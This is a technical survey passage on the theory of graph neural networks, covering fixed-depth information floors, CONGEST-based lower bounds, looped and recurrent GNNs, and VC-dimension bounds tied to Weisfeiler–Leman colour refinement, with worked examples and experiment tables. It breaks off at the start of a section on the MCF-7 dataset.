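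The error caused by a fixed depth depends on how much the right answer depends on distant nodes. Wang, Luo and Wang (2026), in *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth*, define an effective dependency radius as the smallest k for which the best possible prediction from a node's k-step surroundings has an average squared error within a chosen tolerance. Suppose every node on a cycle of n nodes has an independent random value with mean 0 and variance 1. If the target is the average of all n values, it is almost always close to 0 on a large cycle, so a node can return 0 without using any neighbour. If the target is the sum of the values within √n steps, rescaled to variance 1, a five-layer network has access to 11 of the 21 terms at n = 100, and its average squared error is at least 0.48. At n = 10,000 it has access to 11 of 201 terms, and the error is at least 0.95. Wang and colleagues call this minimum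 error an information floor, and retraining at the same depth cannot lower it.

### Depth times width

A network also needs long enough vectors. Jegelka describes results by Loukas (2020), who compared message passing with CONGEST, a model of distributed computing in which every node is a computer and each message has a limited length. Loukas makes the generous assumptions that every node has a unique identifier and that the aggregation and update can be any computable functions. Under these assumptions, a network with at least as many layers as the graph's diameter, and with vectors of unlimited length, can compute anything computable on connected graphs, including whether two graphs are isomorphic.

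If the vectors have a limited length w, the network's width, a network of depth T faces lower bounds. They hold for networks without access to random numbers:

- Detecting cycles and computing the diameter require T × w to grow at least in proportion to n / log n.
- Shortest paths, minimum spanning trees and minimum cuts require T × √w to grow at least in proportion to √n / log n.

The bounds give growth rates but not the number of layers a particular graph needs, because their constants are unspecified. From 1,000 to 100,000 nodes, n / log n grows by a factor of 60 and √n / log n by a factor of 6. The bounds come from bottlenecks in the graph. If a single edge joins two halves of a graph, a network with 10 layers and width 64 can carry at most 640 numbers across it in each direction, however large the halves are. No network of fixed depth and width can compute the diameter of every graph,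 but the bounds concern the hardest graphs of each size, so a network may still do well on easier ones.

Sato and colleagues (2019) used a related comparison to ask how good the answers to combinatorial problems can be. They worked with local algorithms, in which all nodes run the same procedure and each node's output depends only on its surroundings within a fixed distance. Their networks have port numbers but no unique identifiers. By Jegelka's account, such networks can find:

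- a dominating set (nodes chosen so that every other node has a chosen neighbour) at most d + 1 times the smallest possible size, where d is the largest number of neighbours of any node
- a vertex cover (nodes chosen so that every edge has a chosen end) at most twice the smallest possible size.

No network of this kind can guarantee better ratios, and none can guarantee any constant ratio for the maximum matching, the largest set of edges that share no nodes.

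The hexagon shows why, because with port 1 clockwise and port 2 anticlockwise everywhere, all six nodes get the same vector and the network must choose all of them or none. All six nodes form a dominating set three times as large as the smallest, which has two nodes, and a vertex cover twice as large as the smallest, which has three. The network must also choose all six edges or none, and since all six do not form a matching, it can only return an empty one. With random identifiers, which remove this symmetry, networks can come arbitrarily close to the maximum matching, and the ratio for dominating sets falls to just above 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d + 1), which is about 1.83 for the hexagon instead of 3. These results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

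### Repeating one layer until the computation is done

Computing distances on a path takes many steps, but every step is the same. Each node takes the smaller of its own value and one more than its neighbours' smallest value. If the source starts at 0 and every other node starts at a very large number, 9 repetitions solve the path of 10 nodes and 999 solve the path of 1,000. A recurrent GNN likewise applies a single layer repeatedly. In the version that Grohe presents in *Logic and the Power of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks*, it stops when every node has set a flag in its vector.

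Rosenbluth and Grohe (2025), in *Repetition Makes Perfect*, proved that recurrence removes the gap between uniform and non-uniform expressivity at the 1-WL limit. For any computable function that gives equal outputs whenever 1-WL finds no difference, a single recurrent network with sums and ReLU activations can compute it on graphs of every size. The network first simulates 1-WL until each node's vector encodes its colour. Each node then reconstructs from its colour a graph that 1-WL cannot separate from the input, and computes the function on that graph without further messages. This last step relies on a 1992 theorem that recurrent feedforward networks can compute every computable function.

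This result shows what is possible in principle, but the networks in the proof are unlike trained ones. Grohe points out that the numbers in their vectors need unbounded precision, even for a yes-or-no answer. Real hardware uses numbers of fixed length. In *Logical Characterizations of Recurrent Graph Neural Networks with Reals and Floats*, Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues showed that recurrent networks with such numbers have the same expressive power as a rule-based modal logic that can count.

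### Looped networks in practice

Wang and colleagues tested repetition with trained networks. An encoder turns each node's input into a vector, a processor made of message-passing steps updates the vectors K times with the same weights, and a decoder produces the answers. They trained the networks on small graphs with a small K and used a larger K for larger graphs.

Their theory covers tasks in which the correct step brings any two states closer together by a factor ρ below 1. If the network's step is wrong by at most ε each time and its starting vectors are wrong by at most δ, the error after K steps is at most

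ρ^K × δ + ε × (1 − ρ^K) / (1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the second term never exceeds 0.1, no matter how many times the network repeats the step. The decoder can add to this error. Looping provably has lower error than every network of the original depth when the resulting error bound is below the information floor.

Distance on a path doesn't meet the condition, because errors in the distance do not shrink. A network that learns to add 1.01 instead of 1 at each step is wrong by 0.09 at the end of the short path and by 9.99 at the end of the long one.

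In the synthetic experiments, each step mixed a node's input with a weighted average of its neighbours' states. Wang and colleagues pretrained on graphs of 100 to 200 nodes and tested on graphs of 1,000 to 20,000. When they trained every intermediate state of the network to match the true computation, the best K grew with the graph and was close to the true number of steps. On the task whose number of steps grew fastest, however, the best K levelled off at about 2.5 times the training depth, while the true computation took up to 50 steps, because each extra step added a little error and helped less than the one before. With the usual training, on final answers only, the best K stayed at the training depth for every task, and further repetition made the results worse. Repeating the layer more times therefore helped only after training that required knowing the intermediate steps.

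They also tried a practical task, placing the cells of a circuit on a chip. They pretrained a network on synthetic circuits of at most 500 cells, adapted it on labelled circuits of 500 to 1,000 cells, and tested it on circuits of up to 2,800. One form of adaptation retrained all the weights. The other froze the encoder and processor and trained only the decoder and a small controller that corrects the vectors between repetitions. The table gives the error in the predicted positions:

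| Adapted network | Weights trained | 400–600 cells | 2,400–2,800 cells | Real circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original depth, all weights | 5.85 million | 1.48 | 7.54 | 6.78 |
| Looped, all weights | 5.85 million | 1.11 | 5.30 | 6.01 |
| Looped, controller and decoder | 0.17 million | 1.27 | 5.61 | 6.24 |

Looping cut the error by 25 to 30% on the largest synthetic circuits and by 8 to 11% on real ones. The looped networks used only K = 2, so this is weak evidence about long repetition. The best network's error still rose almost fivefold from the smallest circuits to the largest, even though it had been given labelled examples of intermediate size.

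### Limits that repetition leaves in place

Without a marked node or random features, a looped network cannot separate graphs that 1-WL does not separate, such as two triangles and a hexagon, however many rounds it runs. It therefore cannot decide in general whether a graph is connected. If one node is marked as the source, the network can separate these two graphs, because the mark's influence reaches every node in the hexagon but only one of the two triangles.

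A user also has to decide how many rounds, K, to run. Wang and colleagues chose K for each graph size using labelled validation graphs, and they leave choosing it without labels to future work. By Loukas's lower bounds, the number of rounds a fixed-width network needs to compute the diameter must also grow at least in proportion to n / log n on the hardest graphs.

Finally, repeating a layer does not change its trained weights. If a node has more neighbours than any node in training, the sum over its neighbours can fall outside the training range in the first round, and each later round starts from the resulting output.

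## VC-dimension bounds for graph and recursive networks

Even if some setting of the weights computes the right function, training has to find it, or one close to it, from a finite sample of graphs. The sample size needed depends on how flexible the class of networks is, because a class that can fit any labels will fit wrong ones just as easily. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures this flexibility for classifiers with two possible outputs, 0 and 1.

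### Shattering

A class of classifiers shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them with 0s and 1s, some classifier in the class gives exactly those labels. A set of S inputs has 2^S such labellings. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters sets of every size.

A threshold classifier outputs 1 when a number x is at least some threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. These classifiers shatter the single number 5, because θ = 4 gives it a 1 and θ = 6 gives it a 0. They do not shatter the pair 5 and 8, because no threshold gives 1 to the smaller number and 0 to the larger. The same is true of any pair, so the VC dimension is 1.

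A simple network on graphs behaves in the same way. It gives every node the value 1, adds the values up and compares the total with a trainable threshold. Its output depends only on the node count n, so its VC dimension is also 1. If the total is multiplied by a weight that can be negative, the network can also output 1 for small graphs and 0 for large ones. It can then shatter a pair of graphs with 5 and 8 nodes. It cannot shatter any set of three. With 5, 8 and 12 nodes, for example, it cannot output 1 for the smallest and largest graphs and 0 for the middle one. Its VC dimension is therefore 2, even though two graphs with 8 nodes each always get the same output, because the definition requires only that some pair can be shattered.

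The edge-counting layer from the first section outputs n(w₁ + b) + 2m·w₂ for a graph with n nodes and m edges. With a trainable threshold on this output, each graph becomes a point (n, m) in the plane, and each setting of the weights and threshold defines a straight line between the graphs classified as 1 and those classified as 0. Lines can shatter any three points that do not lie on one line, such as (5, 4), (5, 10) and (8, 10), but never four. The network therefore has a VC dimension of 3, with three weights and a threshold.

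The number of weights does not always limit the VC dimension. According to *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs* (2024), even one-layer networks with a single parameter have infinite VC dimension if the graphs can be any size. Most bounds for graph networks therefore fix a maximum graph size n and describe how the VC dimension grows with n.

### How many training graphs the bound asks for

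Let D be the VC dimension of a class of networks and N the number of training graphs, drawn independently from a distribution P. For any δ between 0 and 1, the following holds for every network in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

expected error ≤ training error + √( 2D log(eN/D) / N ) + √( log(1/δ) / (2N) )

Error here means the fraction of wrong answers, and logarithms are natural. The inequality holds for every network in the class, including whichever one training produces.

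The term with D comes from counting labellings. N graphs have 2^N possible labellings, but a class with VC dimension D can produce at most (eN/D)^D of them once N is at least D. With D = 1,000 and N = 10,000, that is at most about 10^1434 labellings out of about 10^3010. Because the class can fit only a tiny fraction of all labellings, a good fit is some evidence that the network has found a real pattern.

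But it is not yet strong evidence. For these values the term with D is about 0.81. With δ = 0.05 the last term adds 0.01, so a network with 5% training error is guaranteed an error of at most 87%, which is worse than guessing. With N = 1,000,000 the term with D falls to about 0.13, and the limit on the error falls to 18%. As Vasileiou and colleagues note, the analysis is meaningful only if the number of samples is much larger than the VC dimension.

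The bound holds for any distribution P. In a VC bound, n is the number of nodes in the largest graph that P can produce. If the bound grows with n, more training graphs are needed to guarantee the same generalisation gap when P can produce larger graphs. Like any bound on the generalisation gap, it gives no guarantee for graphs with more than n nodes.

### Sequences, trees and graphs with cycles

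The first VC bounds for graph networks built on earlier work on networks with simpler inputs. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps a vector called its state. At each step, it uses the same weights to compute a new state from the old state and the next element.

A recursive neural network computes a state for each node of a tree or directed acyclic graph from the node's label and the states of its children, starting with the nodes that have no children. In the expression (2 + 3) × 4, the network first computes states for the three numbers, then for the plus sign, and last for the multiplication sign at the root, whose state summarises the whole expression. A sequence is a tree in which every node has at most one child, so recurrent networks are a special case.

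The children-first order does not exist if the graph has a cycle, because each node on the cycle would have to wait for the others. The 2009 network that Scarselli, Gori and colleagues introduced in *The Graph Neural Network Model* handles cycles by repetition. It takes a graph and one of its nodes and returns a vector for that node. A guide by SAILab, a laboratory at the University of Siena, gives the rule for the states:

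x(v, t+1) = Σ f( label of v, label of the edge, x(u, t), label of u ), summed over the neighbours u of v

Here f is a small feedforward network, and every node uses the same one. The rule repeats until the states stop changing, and a second small network then turns each state into an output. If the rule is a contraction, meaning that it always brings two sets of states closer together, Banach's theorem guarantees that the states converge to a single fixed point.

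For example, suppose an edge joins two nodes A and B with labels 1 and 0, and each node's new state is its label plus half its neighbour's state. Starting from 0, the states of A and B are (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (1.25, 0.5) and (1.25, 0.625) after the first four updates, and they approach 4/3 and 2/3. If each node added twice its neighbour's state instead, the states would grow without limit. They would also do so with a factor of one half if every node had a positive label and three neighbours, because the three halves add up to more than 1. Whether a rule is a contraction can therefore depend on the graph as well as on the weights.

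### The 2018 bounds

*The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of graph and recursive neural networks* (Scarselli, Tsoi and Hagenbuchner, 2018) bounds the VC dimension of the original GNN and of recursive networks. Recurrent networks were already known to have a larger VC dimension than feedforward ones because they process sequences. It was not known whether processing graphs, which are more general than sequences, would increase the VC dimension further. The paper's main result is that the upper bounds for graph and recursive networks are comparable to those for recurrent networks.

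They worked at the node level, so each training example was a graph, one of its nodes and a label for that node. Garg and colleagues describe this setting as a restricted class of graphs, in which a single designated node determines the label.

The bounds depend on the activation function, the non-linear function that each neuron applies. The table follows the comparison in *VC dimension of Graph Neural Networks with Pfaffian activation functions* (D'Inverno, Bianchini and Scarselli, 2025) and adds lower bounds for recurrent networks. In the table, p is the number of weights, n is the largest number of nodes or the sequence length, and all entries omit constant factors.

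| Activation | Feedforward, upper | Recurrent, lower | Recurrent, upper | Recursive, upper | Original GNN, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial (not linear) | p log p | pn | pn | pn | p log n |
| Piecewise polynomial, such as ReLU | p² | pn | p²n | – | p²n log n |
| Sigmoid | p⁴ | pn | p⁴n² | p⁴n² | p⁴n² |

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The GNN bound in its row also covers the similar hyperbolic tangent and arctangent functions. Jegelka gives that bound as p²H²n², where H is the number of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron has at least one weight, so H is at most p and the bound is at most p⁴n².

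Raising the maximum graph size from 50 to 500 nodes multiplies the GNN bound by 100 in the sigmoid row and by about 16 for ReLU.

### Why the bounds grow with the size of the input

These upper bounds all come from counting regions in the space of weights. For S fixed graphs, the network's score on each graph is a function of the p weights, and its answer depends on which side of the threshold the score falls. The surfaces where a score equals the threshold divide the space of weights into regions. Within a region no score crosses the threshold, so all weight settings there give the same answers. Shattering the S graphs requires at least one region for each of the 2^S possible labellings, so a limit on the number of regions gives a limit on S.

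With polynomial activations, the scores are polynomials in the weights, and the number of regions depends on their degree. In *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension of Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Koiran and Sontag use a theorem that bounds the VC dimension by about 2p log(8eK) for polynomials of degree K. If the activation squares its input, the degree roughly doubles with every element of the sequence. After n elements it is of order 2^n, so the bound is of order pn. With linear activations the degree is only n + 1, so the bound is of order p log n.

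For ReLU networks, the VC-dimension bound is the number of weights p times the number of arithmetic operations. Processing n elements takes about pn operations, so the bound is about p²n.

The derivative of the sigmoid s = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is s(1 − s), a polynomial in s. Pfaffian functions are built up in this way, with the derivative of each new function a polynomial in the variables, the functions already built and the new function itself. Like polynomial equations, equations between Pfaffian functions have solutions that form a limited number of connected pieces, whereas sin x = 0 has infinitely many separate solutions.

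D'Inverno and colleagues use this to write a network's whole computation as a list of s equations, with one for each coordinate of each node's vector in each layer. If B is the largest possible number of connected pieces, the VC dimension is at most

2 log B + p(16 + 2 log s)

The limit on B grows like 2 to the power (pU)²/2, where U is the number of computing units, so 2 log B is about p²U². Every node has its own copy of the units, so U is proportional to n, which gives the n² dependence. Sequence length has the same effect in recurrent networks, because unrolling one over n elements gives a feedforward network with n copies of every unit.

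Koiran and Sontag's lower bounds do not look much different from these upper bounds, which they found surprising because the copies all share the same weights. Their proof shows how the same weights can shatter more sequences when the inputs are longer. The network's starting state stores a number between 0 and 1, and the network reads off one binary digit of it at each step. For example, three sequences of length 3 can be marked at steps 1, 2 and 3 respectively, with the network answering with the digit it reads at the mark. The binary number 0.101 then gives the answers 1, 0 and 1, and the eight numbers with three binary digits after the point give all eight labellings. One parameter therefore shatters three sequences of length 3, and in general n sequences of length n. With p weights, the construction shatters a number of sequences proportional to pn.

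This trick needs states of unlimited precision. For recurrent networks whose inputs and states are all 0 or 1, Koiran and Sontag obtained an upper bound that does not depend on the length of the sequence.

In the table, the original GNN with polynomial activations has an upper bound of p log n, which is smaller than the lower bound of pn for recurrent networks, even though a sequence is also a graph. Both bounds can be right only if the 2009 design excludes the recurrent networks used in the lower-bound proof. Its contraction condition may exclude them, because Koiran and Sontag obtain the digits for polynomial activations by repeating the map x → 4x(1 − x), which can push nearby values apart, whereas a contraction always brings them closer together.

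### Do more nodes help or hurt?

According to the last sentence of the 2018 paper's abstract, graph and recursive networks gain in "generalization capability" as the number of connected nodes rises. This is puzzling because the upper bounds on VC dimension grow with the number of nodes, and for a given number of training graphs, a larger bound gives a weaker generalisation guarantee.

The most likely explanation is loose wording. The same abstract begins by describing the VC dimension as an indicator of a method's generalisation capability, so the "capability" that increases is probably the VC dimension itself, the capacity to fit many different labellings. Scarselli's later paper with D'Inverno states that a large VC dimension leads to a large difference between training and test error.

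The sentence might instead mean that larger graphs supply more material to learn from, since every node's surroundings help to train the same shared weights. This is plausible, but the 2018 theorem could not support it, because its setting counts a graph, a node and a label together as one example, however large the graph is. The theorem does support the claim that the guarantee weakens as graphs get larger, but this doesn't show that the networks themselves do worse.

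### Modern message-passing networks

D'Inverno and colleagues extended the sigmoid-type bounds from the 2009 design to networks with a fixed number of layers, separate weights in each layer and a readout. Let L be the number of layers, d the length of the node vectors and q the number of input features per node. The largest term in their bound is of order p²L²n²d². They also state the growth for each quantity separately:

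| Quantity | Growth of the upper bound |
|---|---|
| Number of weights, p | p⁴ |
| Largest number of nodes, n | n² |
| Layers, L | L⁴ |
| Length of node vectors, d | d⁶ |
| Input features per node, q | q² |

The exponents are large because p, L and d depend on each other. In a network that multiplies node vectors by weight matrices, each layer has about 2d² weights, so p is about 2Ld². Substituting this into p²L²n²d² gives L⁴d⁶n², up to a constant. Since Ld is smaller than p, the same term is at most p⁴n².

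A network with three layers, vectors of length 32 and one input feature per node has p = 4,289 parameters. If no graph has more than 30 nodes, there are 2,881 computing units, and the formula for the sigmoid gives an upper bound of about 1.5 × 10^14 on the VC dimension. NCI1, one of the datasets in the experiments, has 4,110 molecules with about 30 nodes on average. The generalisation bound for this network would become informative only with far more than 10^14 training graphs.

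The upper bound does not show that the network will generalise badly, because the true VC dimension may be far lower. Lower bounds would be needed to settle whether the VC dimension of these networks grows quadratically with graph size, as the n² in the upper bound might suggest, and D'Inverno and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis has none.

The lower and upper bounds on VC dimension can be far apart for recurrent networks. For a sigmoid network with 100 weights and sequences of length 1,000, the lower bound is 10^5 and the upper bound is 10^14, ignoring constants. Koiran and Sontag listed this gap among their open questions in 1996, and thought a tight bound was probably too much to expect because a gap remained even for feedforward networks.

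For the same reason, upper bounds are a poor basis for comparing designs. The sigmoid's bound is much larger than ReLU's, but D'Inverno and colleagues attribute the difference to the limits of current mathematics, which make tight bounds harder to obtain for Pfaffian functions such as the sigmoid. The table is therefore not evidence that ReLU networks generalise better. Likewise, graph and recurrent networks may have different VC dimensions, even though their upper bounds were found in 2018 to be about the same.

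Even an exact VC dimension would describe the worst case, because it does not depend on which graphs occur or which weights training tends to produce. Later work obtained tighter bounds by using the data, for example through Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of networks can fit random labels on the given sample.

### What the experiments can confirm

D'Inverno and colleagues also trained networks with arctangent and hyperbolic tangent activations and measured the gap, the training accuracy minus the test accuracy. They used the datasets NCI1, PROTEINS (1,113 graphs averaging 39 nodes) and PTC-MR (344 graphs averaging 14 nodes). In one set of runs they kept three layers and raised the vector length from 8 to 128, and in another they kept the length at 32 and went from two layers to six. They trained each network for 500 passes through the training data and repeated every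 experiment ten times.

The gap grew with both width and depth, as the bounds would suggest. But almost any measure of a network's capacity would predict that larger networks overfit more, so the result does not confirm the exponents 6 and 4. D'Inverno and colleagues say it is hard to establish a precise function linking the VC dimension to the gap.

Although the upper bound increases with n, in the experiments the gap tended to grow faster with vector length on PTC-MR, which has small graphs, than on PROTEINS, which has larger ones. D'Inverno and colleagues suggest that a network of fixed design might overfit less as graphs get bigger. This comparison doesn't settle the question, because PTC-MR also has less than a third as many graphs as PROTEINS and a different task. A fair test would vary graph size while keeping the number of graphs and the task the same.

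They also tested the idea that the bound should count 1-WL colours rather than nodes. Nodes with the same colour always get the same vector, so a network needs only one set of units per colour, and the number of colours can replace the number of nodes, n, in the bound. When they split the NCI1 molecules into four groups by the ratio of nodes to colours, the generalisation gap was larger in the groups with more colours per node.

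## VC dimension and the number of graphs a network can tell apart

*WL meet VC* (Morris, Geerts and colleagues, 2023) proved the first lower bounds on the VC dimension of message-passing networks and, in one setting, its exact value. In that setting, the graphs have at most n nodes, each node has a fixed number of binary features, and the networks have L layers of any width. The VC dimension then equals the largest number of such graphs that L rounds of 1-WL can all separate from one another.

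There are 52 non-isomorphic graphs with at most five nodes and no features. One round of 1-WL records only how many neighbours each node has, which sorts these graphs into 49 classes. A second round separates the remaining three pairs, one of which is the path of five nodes and the triangle with a separate edge. On these graphs, one-layer networks have a VC dimension of 49 and two-layer networks have one of 52. From six nodes on, the VC dimension is smaller than the number of graphs, because 1-WL cannot tell two triangles from a hexagon. It still grows very quickly with the number of nodes. One round sorts the 12 million or so graphs with ten nodes into 16,016 classes, and later rounds separate many more.

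### Why the two numbers are equal

Let m be the largest number of graphs that L rounds of colour refinement can tell apart from one another. Any set of m + 1 graphs contains two with equal colour counts. Every L-layer network gives those two graphs the same output, so none can label one 0 and the other 1, and the class does not shatter the set. This argument holds for any width, aggregation, update and readout.

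For the other direction, take m graphs that 1-WL does separate. The proof builds a network that works as a lookup table:

1. Place the m graphs side by side as one large graph with at most n × m nodes. By the 2018 theorem on matching 1-WL, some L-layer network gives two of these nodes the same vector only if they have the same colour.
2. Let the readout add up each graph's node vectors and turn the total into a single whole number, with a base so large that different colour counts give different numbers. Call the number of the i-th graph cᵢ.
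3. For each i, add a unit that equals 1 if the input graph's number x is cᵢ, and 0 otherwise. With clip limiting a value to the range 0 to 1, clip(x − cᵢ + 1) is 1 if x is at least cᵢ, and clip(cᵢ − x + 1) is 1 if x is at most cᵢ. The clip of their sum minus 1 is 1 only if both hold.
4. Add up the m units, with weight 1 for the graphs that should get the label 1 and weight 0 for the others.

Changing only the last m weights produces every possible labelling, so the class shatters the m graphs. The network needs vectors of length up to 2nm, which is 520 for the 52 small graphs. For narrower networks, m is still an upper bound on the VC dimension, but the number of weights may give a smaller upper bound.

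The proof also works for networks based on k-WL or on subgraphs if the stronger test replaces 1-WL. These tests separate more graphs, so the corresponding networks have a larger VC dimension. Morris and colleagues conclude that if 1-WL can separate many graphs in a dataset, a sufficiently expressive network will need many training samples to generalise well. The theorem supports this only for the worst case, in which the labels may follow no pattern.

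### Graphs of any size, and one weight

Without a limit on n, the number of separable graphs is infinite, and so is the VC dimension. In the lookup-table proof, however, the network gets wider as the number of graphs grows. Morris and colleagues therefore proved the stronger result that the VC dimension is infinite even for networks with two layers and vectors of length two.

Their method is bit extraction, which stores all the answers as binary digits of one number, as in Koiran and Sontag's proof. A recurrent network reaches later digits by taking more steps, while a message-passing network with a fixed number of layers can reach them through nodes with more neighbours instead. If 4^k neighbours each send the weight ρ, the messages sum to 4^k × ρ, which moves the binary point of ρ by 2k places.

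In *A note on the VC dimension of 1-dimensional GNNs*, Daniëls and Geerts give a simpler construction with one layer and one number per node. Every node starts with the value 1. The layer subtracts the sum of the neighbours' values from a whole-number weight γ. A tent-shaped activation function then returns 1 if the result is −2 and 0 if it is any other whole number. A node therefore gets the value 1 if it has exactly γ + 2 neighbours, and the readout counts such nodes.

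Suppose graph 1 consists of two separate stars with 3 and 5 leaves, and graph 2 of two separate stars with 4 and 5 leaves. Four values of γ then produce all four labellings:

| γ | γ in binary | The network counts nodes with | Output on graph 1 | Output on graph 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 | 2 neighbours | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 01 | 3 neighbours | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 neighbours | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 5 neighbours | 1 | 1 |

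The last binary digit of γ is the output on graph 1, and the digit before it is the output on graph 2. To shatter b graphs, let the j-th graph contain a star with q + 2 leaves for every number q below 2^b whose j-th binary digit from the right is 1. The graphs get large quickly as b grows, and with b = 10 each has between about 260,000 and 390,000 nodes.

The tent function is unusual, but ReLU units can compute it as max(0, x + 3) − 2 max(0, x + 2) + max(0, x + 1). A one-layer ReLU network with three numbers per node can therefore shatter the same graphs.

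The tent network has two weights, γ and the −1 that multiplies the neighbours' sum. One weight is enough if the activation function is a sine. Each node computes sin(π/2 × γ × (1 + number of neighbours)), where γ is a fraction whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. In the j-th graph, one node has 4^j − 1 neighbours, so it computes sin(π/2 × 4^j × γ). The digits before the j-th add only full periods of the sine, and the output is at least 0.86 if the j-th digit is 1 and at most 0.5 if it is 0. All other nodes have 4^(b+1) − 1 neighbours, so their values are 0.

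Daniëls and Geerts chose such activation functions because of a 2024 result by Bravo and colleagues. With a smooth function such as the sine, an L-layer network with one number per node can match L rounds of 1-WL on graphs of every size, which is the most its depth allows. Even this small network has infinite VC dimension.

### Weights with a limited number of bits

These constructions need weights of unlimited precision. If γ has b bits, the star-counting network has a VC dimension of exactly b. It can shatter b graphs, as above, but not b + 1, because that would take 2^(b+1) different labellings and γ has only 2^b possible values. Morris and colleagues also proved a VC dimension of b for their two-layer networks, whose weights have a length proportional to b.

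The counting argument also limits the VC dimension of real networks. A network with P weights of b bits each has at most 2^(Pb) settings, so its VC dimension is at most P × b, however large the graphs are. The three-layer network from the previous section has 4,289 parameters, so its VC dimension is at most 137,248 if it stores them as 32-bit numbers. In the earlier inequality, the term with D would then be about 0.38 for ten million training graphs and 0.05 for a billion. Few graph datasets are large enough for this guarantee to be useful.

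Morris and colleagues see their result as another reason to store weights with fewer bits. Using fewer bits would help only if training used the last digits of the weights to store labels, and they found no clear difference between 32-bit and 64-bit weights.

### Counting colours instead of nodes

A limit on the number of colours also keeps the VC dimension finite, even if both the precision and the graph size are unlimited. Let u be the largest number of different 1-WL colours in any single graph, once the colouring has stopped changing. Morris and colleagues call the number of colours in a graph its colour complexity. They consider networks that aggregate with sums and have L layers, vectors of length d and P = d(2dL + L + 1) + 1 weights. If the activation function is piecewise linear with p pieces, the VC dimension is at most of order

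L × P × log(p × u × P)

For ReLU, p is 2. Like the colour-based bound of D'Inverno and colleagues, the proof needs only one set of units per colour, so it merges all nodes of the same colour into one. Each edge of the merged graph is labelled with the number of neighbours of one colour that a node of another colour has. Counting regions in the space of weights then gives the bound.

A path of 1,000 nodes has 500 colours, because two nodes share a colour only if they are equally far from their nearest ends. A star with 1,000 leaves has two colours. A regular graph is one in which every node has the same number of neighbours. If all its nodes also have the same feature, it has one colour (u = 1), even with a million nodes, because RELABEL receives the same input at every node, as it did for the hexagon.

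The number u counts the colours within one graph, not across the whole class. A cycle and a four-neighbour grid that wraps around each have one colour, but 1-WL separates them after one round. 1-WL can therefore tell infinitely many regular graphs apart, while a network of fixed width and depth has a finite VC dimension on them. Shattering larger and larger sets of these graphs would take wider and wider networks.

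The bound grows slowly with graph size because u appears only inside a logarithm. For a ReLU network with 4,289 weights, raising u from 50 to 500 increases the bound by about 18%. The same increase in n multiplies the 2018 bound for ReLU by about 16. The dependence on u cannot be much weaker than logarithmic. A small fixed network shatters the b graphs made of stars, which have 2^b colours each, so its VC dimension grows at least in proportion to log u.

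### What happened in training

Morris and colleagues also trained networks on six datasets of proteins and small molecules. They used 90% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing, and averaged the results over five runs. In one experiment they kept the networks at five layers and varied their width. The table gives accuracies in percent for ENZYMES, which has 600 proteins in six classes, and MCF-7, which has 27,770 molecules in two classes.

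| Width | ENZYMES, training | ENZYMES, test | Gap | MCF-7, training | MCF-7, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 5.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 | −0.3 |
| 16 | 76.8 | 41.7 | 35.1 | 96.0 | 93.2 | 2.8 |
| 256 | 98.2 | 54.7 | 43.5 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 5.7 |
| 1,024 | 99.8 | 54.3 | 45.5 | 99.8 | 93.8 | 6.0 |

On ENZYMES the gap between training and test accuracy rose from about 5 points to over 45 as the networks got wider, which is the direction the bound predicts. But test accuracy also more than doubled, so a user would still prefer one of the wide networks. The narrowest network had a small gap because it fitted almost nothing. Between widths 256 and 1,024 the number of weights grows about sixteenfold, but the gap hardly changes because training accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

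The bound also gives no guarantee for any of the ENZYMES networks. By the formula for P, even the narrowest has about 185 weights. With five layers, L × P is 925 before the logarithm, which already exceeds the 540 training graphs. *Generalization Bounds for Spectral GNNs via Fourier Domain Analysis* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Esser and colleagues that VC bounds for graph networks are often loose or even trivial. Bounds that use the data, such as the margin between the two classes, are meant to avoid this.

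The other main experiment kept the width at 64 and varied the number of layers L. For each L, Morris and colleagues counted how many graphs in the dataset L rounds of 1-WL can tell apart. Each cell gives this count, followed by the gap in percentage points:

| Layers | ENZYMES | MUTAGENICITY | NCI1 | MCF-7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 385; 7.0 | 2,819; 1.5 | 2,889; 6.6 | 11,533; −0.2 |
| 1 | 595; 14.4 | 3,624; 8.9 | 3,906; 13.4 | 25,417; −0.1 |
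| 2 | 595; 30.8 | 4,239; 14.4 | 4,027; 17.8 | 26,872; −0.1 |
| 3 | 595; 39.3 | 4,317; 16.6 | 4,039; 16.3 | 27,048; 0.0 |
| 4 | 595; 37.1 | 4,317; 16.4 | 4,039; 16.6 | 27,059; −0.1 |

The gaps here are the differences between the mean accuracies. The paper gives a gap of 39.9 for ENZYMES with two layers, but its accuracies of 93.5% and 62.7% differ by 30.8 percentage points.

On MUTAGENICITY and NCI1 the count and the gap level off at about the same depth, and Morris and colleagues take this as support for their theorem. They say the same of ENZYMES, but it fits less well, because its count stops at 595 after one round while the gap keeps rising from 14 points to 39. The gap may also have levelled off because training accuracy had reached 97% to 100% by the second layer on MUTAGENICITY and NCI1, and by the third on ENZYMES, which left the gap little room to grow.

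A third experiment tested capacity more directly by training networks on random labels. The inputs were trees in which the root has two children and all other nodes are leaves of those children. With 70 nodes there are about 30 such trees. Networks of width 4 could not get above 75% accuracy on the random labels, while networks of width 64 or 256 fitted them almost perfectly. Morris and colleagues present this as a test of the result on bits, because a wider network can imitate one whose weights have more bits. But a wider network also has more weights, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

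### The case of MCF-7

MCF-7 looks like the strongest counterexample to the theory. After four rounds, 1-WL separates 27,059 of its graphs, more than the 24,993 in the training set, so a wide enough network could fit any labels on nearly the whole dataset. Yet the generalisation gap in the layer experiment was zero.

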